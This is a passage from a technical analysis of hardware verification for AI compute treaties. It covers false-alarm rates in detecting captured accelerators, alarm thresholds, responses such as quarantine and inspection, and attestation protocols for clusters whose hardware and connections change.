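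Suppose, purely for illustration, that the owner secretly captures one server a week and opens all eight of its accelerators. Nobody knows the real rate. Suppose also that the verifier flags every accelerator that is away for more than a minute, and that this catches every capture. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged accelerator was captured:

P(C | F) = P(F | C)·P(C) / [P(F | C)·P(C) + P(F | H)·P(H)]

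Here C means the owner captured the accelerator that day, H means it is healthy, and F means the verifier flagged it.

- P(C) is 8 accelerators in 7 × 100,000 accelerator-days, or 0.0000114.
- P(F | C) is 1, by assumption.
- P(F | H) is 320 accelerators (40 servers) in 100,000, or 0.0032.
- P(H) is almost exactly 1.

The probability that a flagged accelerator has been captured is 0.0000114 / (0.0000114 + 0.0032), or 0.36 percent. Of every 281 flagged accelerators, 280 would be healthy, even though the test detects every capture.

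The probability that a flagged accelerator has been tampered with depends heavily on the assumed rate of tampering. Capturing the 4,030 H100s in Shavit's example over a year would mean capturing about ten servers a week. At that rate, the probability would be 3.4 percent, so 28 of every 29 flagged accelerators would still be healthy.

Ten captures a week would be hard to detect in the yearly total of absences because the normal rate is uncertain. Forty absences a day is 14,600 a year, and the captures would add roughly 500, or 3.4 percent. If outages were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 120, so a verifier who knew the normal rate precisely could notice the increase. But published failure rates differ by a factor of almost three, and an owner could attribute the extra absences to a bad batch of memory.

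### How long to wait before raising an alarm

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to ignore short absences. If the verifier sends a challenge every T_hb seconds, allows w seconds for each answer, and raises an alarm after m missed answers in a row, the rule from a single missed answer becomes

m·T_hb + w < T_cap

With a challenge every minute and one second to answer, m can be at most 59 for a capture time of an hour and at most 4 for a capture time of five minutes.

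Waiting for a second missed heartbeat before raising an alarm can prevent many false alarms. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send 144 million heartbeats a day at this rate, so if the network lost one in a million, 144 healthy accelerators would miss a heartbeat every day. Two losses in a row would be extremely rare if losses were independent, but they often aren't. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and a bad enough slowdown could make many heartbeats late.

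Longer waits help less. If both kinds of outage in the working case end at random, the number of healthy servers still missing after τ hours is, per day,

N(τ) = 30·e^(−τ/2.2) + 10·e^(−τ/72)

The table uses this formula and the assumption of one captured server a week.

| Alarm after | Healthy servers flagged per day | Chance that a flagged accelerator was captured, if captures take longer than this |
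|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 0.36% |
| 5 minutes | 39 | 0.37% |
| 1 hour | 29 | 0.49% |
| 6 hours | 11 | 1.3% |
| 24 hours | 7 | 2.0% |

The last column is valid only if the threshold is below T_cap. If an attacker needs five hours, a verifier who waits six will miss every capture, and all 11 daily alarms will be false. The verifier would notice only that there were fewer alarms. The threshold should therefore be well below the best estimate of T_cap, although this brings back some of the false alarms.

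An enclosure with a tamper response could reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks. If it raised a reliable lower limit on capture time from just over one hour to just over six, the verifier could wait longer and flag 11 healthy servers a day instead of 29.

The ten long repairs still trigger false alarms at any safe threshold. A server that spends three days with a vendor has been away long enough for almost any attack, and someone has probably opened it for legitimate reasons, so the length of its absence can't distinguish repair from tampering. Error logs are little help because the owner can fake a fault, or cause a real one, before taking the server away.

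Other evidence, such as the state of a seal, can help distinguish captures from ordinary repairs. Suppose the verifier waits an hour, so a flagged accelerator has a 0.49 percent chance of having been captured. Suppose also, again only for illustration, that a seal shows damage in 90 percent of captures and 1 percent of ordinary repairs. A damaged seal would raise the chance of capture to about 31 percent, and an intact one would lower it to about 0.05 percent.

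### What to do about an alarm

Cluster operators already deal with suspect machines in stages. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that tries progressively more invasive repairs on a faulty server and checks its health after each one, until the server recovers or needs replacing. A verifier could also begin with measures that take little effort, such as sending a second challenge by another route. The later options differ mainly in how much harm a mistake would do.

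| Response | Cost if the accelerator is healthy | Result if someone captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors' time, and idle hardware until they arrive | They find the attack only if it left a mark |
| Quarantine and fresh enrolment | Idle hardware until the verifier registers a new key | The old key is useless, but altered hardware may pass |
| Supervised maintenance | A witness at every repair | The owner loses the chance to attack during declared repairs |
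| Automatic disabling | The accelerator itself, or its use until someone unlocks it | The chip stops working, but a copied key may not |

**Inspection.** With a one-hour threshold, inspectors would have to examine 29 servers a day, or about 85,000 accelerators a year. At Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, one cluster would need 85 inspectors, or about 32 with a six-hour threshold. These numbers are probably too high, because eight accelerators in the same server should be quicker to check than eight in different places. Inspectors could also examine only a random sample of the flagged machines, but most of the hardware they checked would still be healthy.

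**Quarantine and fresh enrolment.** The verifier immediately stops accepting the accelerator's old key and registers a new one when the machine returns. This removes the need to determine whether anyone copied the old key. In the clusters described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a repaired server must pass a 2 to 2.5 hour stress test of its GPUs, CPU and network connections before it returns, and operators could enrol the new key during that test.

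A replacement key has to be independent of the old secrets. The H100 derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip, so an attacker who had read the fuses could derive the next key too. With a chip like this, the verifier would have to stop using the accelerator for verified work or rely on a separate security chip that could generate a new key at random. The verifier would also need an inspection to rule out added hardware.

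The main problem with false alarms is delay. The average number of servers in quarantine is the number that enter per day multiplied by the days each one stays. If 29 servers a day each waited three days for an inspector, 87 would be idle at any time, or 0.7 percent of the cluster. If an inspector worked on site and each wait lasted 2.5 hours, three would be idle. Owners already keep spare machines for failures, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need 5 percent more GPUs to stay available 99.9 percent of the time.

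**Supervised maintenance.** The owner announces a repair, and an inspector or camera that the verifier trusts watches the server from when it goes offline until it returns. This suits the ten long repairs a day because it provides evidence that nobody tampered with the server while it was offline. A vendor's workshop is harder to watch than the data centre, so it may be simpler to revoke the key of every accelerator that leaves the building and enrol its replacement as a new device. Sudden failures would still cause alarms, since nobody can schedule an observer for them.

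**Automatic disabling.** Permanently disabling every accelerator that was away for more than an hour would destroy 232 healthy ones a day. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, this would cost about $7 million a day. It would also add little to verification, because an owner who has copied a key can afford to lose the chip, and the verifier has to revoke the key whether or not the chip is disabled.

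Even a reversible lockout can halt a training job for hours. In Lablup's cluster, some replacement hardware could not rejoin because nobody had renewed its GPU licences, and automatic restarts kept failing because the job needed 60 servers. Nobody suspected tampering. The operators prevented a repeat by switching to licences that could move between machines, but a treaty verifier could not do the same without giving up the link between a permission and a particular chip. Training software that tolerates missing servers would reduce the disruption. Salpekar and colleagues designed a method that keeps the rest of a cluster training when a server fails. On about 100,000 GPUs, it raised the productive share of training time from 44 to 80 percent.

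### Outages that affect many machines

The calculations so far treat outages as independent, but a failed switch cuts off every server that depends on it, and a power failure can take a whole building offline. Large training jobs also put unusual strain on the power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes power draw swinging by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop work at the same time.

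With an alarm threshold of one hour, a two-hour power cut would make 12,500 servers suspect at once. An inspection team that could examine 29 servers a day would need 14 months to examine them. Quarantine would stop all verified work until the verifier had enrolled 100,000 new keys, and no maintenance team could have a witness at every rack. Automatic disabling would destroy $3 billion of accelerators, so anyone who could cut the power for two hours could cause that loss.

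If the verifier excused absences with an obvious common cause, an owner planning a capture could arrange a power cut. It is safer to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's electricity, using battery-powered tamper sensors, seals, and cameras with their own supply. If these show nothing suspicious, the verifier can let most of the cluster resume work while it inspects a sample. Without them, it would have to choose between a long shutdown and trusting the owner.

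### Deliberate noise

An owner can also cause more false alarms on purpose. Switching off 29 extra servers a day for two hours each would double the inspectors' work at the one-hour threshold. The owner would lose only 464 of the cluster's 2.4 million daily accelerator-hours, or 0.02 percent. After a few months, inspectors might start to treat alarms as routine, or the two sides might agree on a higher threshold at which real attacks would go undetected.

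A treaty could make noise more expensive by giving each cluster an allowance of unexplained absences and charging the owner for inspections beyond it. The allowance would have to cover a month with unusually many failures, and published failure rates vary too much to be a reliable basis for setting it. The verifier could first measure the cluster's failure rate during a trial period, but the owner would then have a reason to make the cluster look unreliable.

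Noise can also come from a few machines that are known to fail often. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions from large jobs, which often happened because operators suspected that a server was slow. An attacker could exploit such a server's record, since nobody would be surprised to see it offline again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes clusters whose operators identify machines with repeated failures by using a two-strike rule for each health check. A verifier could apply a similar rule to absences, including those below the alarm threshold, and require a supervised repair or a replacement after the second. This would also make it harder to spread an attack over several short absences, if the method allowed the attacker to pause and return the chip to its server in between.

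## Clusters whose machines and connections change

A verifier can detect a missing chip only if it has a list of the chips that should respond and a route for each response. Repairs and upgrades change the list, and faults cut the routes. A verifier with an outdated list will raise alarms about chips that were removed months ago and overlook new ones that nobody enrolled.

In DARPA, Ibrahim and colleagues assume that every device has the identities of all the others before deployment, and that some path always connects any two of them. Devices may move only between runs of the protocol. If a fault splits the network, every device on one side records every device on the other as absent.

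### Electing a new leader

SCAPI, the protocol that Kohnhäuser and colleagues designed, relies on a leader device to issue a new group secret in each period. If the leader breaks down, nobody receives the next secret. They therefore reserve the last part of each period for an election:

1. A device that has not received the new secret by a set time generates one of its own. It announces this to its neighbours and offers them the secret together with its identity number.
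2. Each device keeps the lowest number it has heard and the secret that came with it, and passes both on.
3. A device that hears only from devices with higher numbers becomes the new leader.

As in an ordinary update, a device that is already locked out cannot take part, and an attacker can block the messages but cannot forge them. The original leader has the lowest number in the network, so it resumes its role if it returns in time for the election.

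### Merging reports that overlap

SCAPI's ordinary reports travel up a tree, which works badly if devices move, because a parent may go out of range before it has passed on the reports from the devices below it. In a version for moving networks, each device broadcasts its report to nearby devices, merges the reports it receives with its own, and broadcasts again whenever this adds a new device to its report. Eventually every device holds the same report, and the operator can collect it from any of them.

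One device's value can now arrive by two routes, which XOR cannot handle. If one report contains A_1 ⊕ A_2 and another contains A_2 ⊕ A_3, merging them gives A_1 ⊕ A_3, and device 2 has vanished. Kohnhäuser and colleagues use bitwise OR instead, because a 1 merged with another 1 is still 1:

1. Each device hashes its device key together with the operator's timestamp and converts the result into a position in a string of n + s bits. Here n is the number of devices and s is a security setting, which they set to 128.
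2. It sets the bit at that position to 1. In a second string, of n bits, it sets the bit that stands for its own identity.
3. Devices merge reports by applying OR to both strings.
4. The operator recalculates the positions for all the devices listed in the second string. It accepts the report only if the first string matches exactly and the second lists at least half the network.

The report is 2n + s bits long. For 100,000 devices that is 200,128 bits, or 25,016 bytes, about twice the 12,516 bytes of the XOR version. Listing a separate 16-byte value for each device would take 1.6 megabytes.

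The OR report tolerates slightly fewer captured devices than the XOR report, because a single bit is easier to guess than a 16-byte value. The XOR report is reliable if an attacker has captured fewer than n/2 devices, and the OR report if the attacker has captured fewer than n/2 − s. For 100,000 devices and s = 128, the limit falls from 50,000 to 49,872. An attacker who has captured fewer devices than this has to guess the bits of at least 128 uncaptured devices to reach half the network. Each guess has at most a one-in-two chance of success, so the forgery succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

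The difference is much larger in small networks. With 1,000 devices the limit falls from 500 to 372, and with 256 or fewer the proof gives no guarantee.

### How often moving devices cause false alarms

Kohnhäuser and colleagues simulated devices that moved at random around a square kilometre at 5 to 15 metres per second, with a radio range of 50 metres. They allowed 2.5 minutes for distributing the secret and another 2.5 for an election, so a full period lasted five minutes. That is short enough to detect captures that take at least ten minutes.

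With 60 devices, the first false alarm came after 2.4 days on average. In a denser network, whose radios could cover at most 43 percent of the area, it came after about 65 days. The usual cause was a single device that moved away and met no others before its secret expired. This hardly affected the rest of the network. Results varied widely between runs, so the first false alarm may come sooner than either average.

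The 43 percent figure is for 90 devices. At the same rate per device, a network of 100,000 would have about 17 false alarms a day, so a long wait for the first false alarm in a small network doesn't mean that false alarms will be rare in a large one.

The researchers also switched off the leader. In a network of 60 devices, all the working devices agreed on a new one within 150 seconds on average. In a network of 100, the complete OR report typically reached every device within five minutes. The 100-device test is evidence only of speed, because the security proof does not cover networks that small.

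### What later protocols have solved

Ahmadi and colleagues grade protocols by how much a network can change during attestation. In a "highly dynamic" network, devices can drop out, return, and appear beside new neighbours without warning. Of the eight protocols that can detect a captured device, only SCAPI, slimIoT and PASTA are designed for such networks.

PASTA, from 2019, has no leader. *A Practical Attestation Protocol for Autonomous Embedded Systems* describes it as fully decentralised and able to withstand the failure of any device. Many cheap devices check one another, and none has to be trustworthy. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a device sends attestation requests only to devices that were healthy in the previous round.

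Other protocols handle movement but not physical capture. In *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure their own software on a schedule and store the results until a verifier collects them. The network's connections can therefore change during the measurements, which SEDA doesn't allow. Devices can also measure themselves at different times, so that only a few are busy at once. But an attacker who has extracted a device's key could later fill any gap in its stored results with forged ones, because no other device has a copy of the results.

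In *PADS* (2018), devices exchange records of one another's status until the records agree. If the network is split, the verifier cannot always determine whether a device is healthy or compromised, so the protocol also allows the status "unknown". A compromised device can exploit this by staying away from the others. To detect captures, a verifier would have to treat an "unknown" device as absent once the capture time had passed.

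For small embedded devices, researchers have workable ways to handle movement and the loss of a leader, but they have made less progress on reporting the topology itself. Ibrahim and colleagues listed this as an optional goal of an ideal protocol, but Ahmadi and colleagues knew of no collective protocol that did it.

### From moving devices to changing data centres

Data-centre staff replace accelerators and move them between racks, and scheduling software assigns them to different jobs. Some clusters also have optical switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, so an operator can change which machines are directly connected without moving any cables.

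| Change | Does the accelerator stop answering? | What the verifier does with its entry in the enrolment list |
|---|---|---|
| It starts work on another job | No | Leaves it alone |
| An optical switch gives it new neighbours | Not if heartbeats use a separate network | Leaves it alone, but updates any record of connections |
| Staff move it to another rack | Yes, while it is unplugged | Changes the location, and enrols it afresh if the move outlasts the capture time |
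| Staff replace it | Yes, permanently | Revokes the old key and adds the new chip |
| A fault cuts it off from the verifier | It appears to | Keeps it, but marks the chip as unheard |

New connections between accelerators matter only in protocols where accelerators verify each other. In SCAPI, two newly connected devices must agree on a channel key, which took 48 milliseconds on the researchers' microcontrollers. If the verifier's own machine challenges every accelerator directly, rewiring the training network doesn't affect the check that each one is present.

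### Replacing a rack

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 enrolled accelerators, capturing one takes at least an hour, and the verifier's machine challenges each one every minute. The owner wants to replace an old rack of 72 accelerators with a new rack.

| Time | Event | Accelerators on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The owner gives the serial numbers of the 72 old chips and the 72 new ones | 100,000 |
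| 09:00 | Staff switch off the old rack, and the verifier revokes its 72 keys | 99,928 |
| 11:00 | The new rack is in place, and an inspector checks its seals and serial numbers | 99,928 |
| 11:15 | The verifier enrols the 72 new keys and begins to challenge them | 100,000 |

Revoking the old keys immediately means the verifier doesn't need to know whether the old rack goes to a laboratory. The chips can still train models, though, so the verifier still needs to know where they go. They should come off the cluster's list but stay on any wider register of AI chips.

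The 15-minute gap between the inspection and the first challenge is safe only because it is much shorter than the capture time. If the new rack had to wait overnight for a network cable, the inspector would have to stay with it or come back in the morning.

The verifier must also compare identities. The list has 100,000 entries before and after the swap, so counting valid answers would not reveal an undeclared swap.

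With a collective protocol, more machines need the update. In DARPA, each of the other 99,928 accelerators would need the identities and public keys of the new ones. Otherwise they would ignore the new rack's heartbeats and report the old rack as absent in every round. SCAPI needs less work, because the operator can enrol a device at any time by giving it the current group secret. But the operator must also remove the keys of the 72 old devices from its calculation of the expected answer, or the yes-or-no result will always be "no".

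If staff moved the old rack to another hall instead of replacing it, the same 72 chips would return. A 20-minute move would interrupt the heartbeats but be too short for a capture, so the verifier could keep the keys and update only the location. After a three-hour move, the verifier would have to treat the chips as new arrivals unless someone had watched them throughout.

### A cable cut between two halls

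A partition is harder to handle because the chips on the far side may be healthy. Suppose the same cluster has 60,000 accelerators in a north hall and 40,000 in a south hall, and uses SCAPI with periods that start on the hour and the half hour. The fibre between the halls fails at 13:55.

At 14:00 the leader, in the north hall, issues the secret for the period that starts at 14:30. The south hall doesn't receive it, so at 14:15 its accelerators hold an election and agree on a different secret. If engineers repair the fibre at 14:20, the halls can communicate because they still share the secret for the current period. The south hall then adopts the north hall's new secret, because the original leader has the lowest number.

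After 14:30 the two halls no longer share a current secret. If the repair is finished at 17:00, messages can cross again, but neither hall will accept the other's. Kohnhäuser and colleagues propose the election as a remedy for partitions, and it does keep each side running. However, they describe no step for reuniting two sides whose secrets have diverged.

The enrolment list still contains 100,000 accelerators. If the operator asks the north hall for a report with names, the report lists 60,000 healthy devices and 40,000 missing ones. The south hall can produce a report on its own 40,000, but the operator will reject it because it covers less than half of the network.

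The operator could enrol the south hall again, but this would require 40,000 trusted registrations because of one broken cable. Sending each accelerator the north hall's secret, encrypted with its old device key, would be quicker but unsafe, since anyone who had captured an accelerator while the cable was broken would also have that key.

Another option is to split the list and treat the south hall as a separate cluster. Its accelerators kept locking out absent devices throughout the cut, so their report is useful evidence. But an attacker would then need to capture only 20,000 accelerators to forge that report, down from 50,000.

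A simpler solution is for the verifier to keep a guarded machine in each hall, with its own power supply and a copy of the list. Each machine keeps challenging the accelerators in its hall while the fibre is down. When the connection returns, the two machines combine their logs. If the south hall's log has no gaps, all 40,000 entries stay on the list without an inspection.

The two copies of the list could still diverge during the cut. One safe rule would be to let either machine remove an accelerator but let neither add one until the connection returns. Removals are easy to merge because an accelerator that either machine has removed stays removed. Additions are riskier because the south hall's machine might enrol a chip that the north hall's machine had just rejected. The drawback is that replacements installed during the cut can't do verified work until the connection returns.

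Comparing the logs could also expose a stolen key. If the logs show the same accelerator answering both machines in the same minute while the halls were supposedly disconnected, either someone had copied its key or the owner had a hidden link between the halls.

### Google's list of parts

The rack example treats an accelerator as a single item on a list, but a modern server has several components that run their own firmware and can be replaced separately. *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how Google manages this in its data centres. A machine might have one root of trust that measures the software on its main processor and another that does the same for a network card.

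1. When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google's management software records which roots of trust it should contain. It updates this record after part swaps and upgrades.
2. The software produces a signed policy for the machine. For each root of trust, the policy gives the manufacturer's root certificate, a unique hardware identity, the expected firmware and measurements, and the component's position in the machine.
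3. The policy also has a unique serial number. When the intended hardware or software changes, Google issues a new policy and revokes the old one.
4. Before the job scheduler gives the machine any work, it fetches the policy from the machine itself and checks the signature against a local list of revoked policies.
5. The scheduler sends a fresh nonce to each root of trust and compares the signed answers with the policy. The machine receives user data and credentials only if everything matches.

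Storing the policy on the machine lets the scheduler work without an online central database. This is safe because the machine cannot alter a signed policy without detection, and revocation prevents it from presenting an old one.

If a machine fails attestation, Google keeps customers' work off it and automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software. Most failures come from bugs in software updates, so Google also halts any update that causes failures to rise. A treaty verifier would need similar caution, because a faulty update could make thousands of healthy machines fail attestation at once.

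Google's policies come close to the enrolment list that a verifier would need for an AI cluster, but Google owns the machines and signs the policies itself. Hsu and colleagues' ESAU similarly defines the network to be checked as the devices that its owner has authenticated. If the owner is the suspect, the verifier has to approve each change, because otherwise the owner could legitimise any swap by signing a new policy. The verifier also needs recent revocation lists, which an owner who controls the network could delay.

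The comparison in step 5 would not detect a capture either, so the verifier would have to combine the policy with a record of when each component was absent.

### Clusters of mixed hardware

Reuel and colleagues list remote attestation for disaggregated machines and for mixed devices as an open question. They want a way to verify which chips belong to the same cluster, because most hardware-based checks on a training run depend on knowing which chips took part. They name Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source root-of-trust designs, as starting points.

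Google's system partly solves this, since one policy can cover components from several manufacturers. A policy for a cluster of 12,500 servers, each with eight accelerators, eight network cards and two CPUs, would have to list 225,000 components. Each component would also have to send its own heartbeats. If only the CPU sent them, the owner could remove an accelerator and the server would still appear to be present.

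Different types of hardware also take different amounts of time to capture. Suppose opening an accelerator takes six hours but opening a network card takes 20 minutes. In SCAPI all devices share one group secret, which a captured card would expose, so the period for the whole cluster could be at most ten minutes. A verifier that challenged each component directly could check the cards every few minutes and the accelerators every few hours. It would have to revise these intervals whenever the owner installed a new model of either.

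Even a complete list of components would not show how they were connected, so an owner might still attach unapproved chips to approved ones. Inspectors could check the cabling, but an optical switch would let the owner change the connections after the inspectors left.
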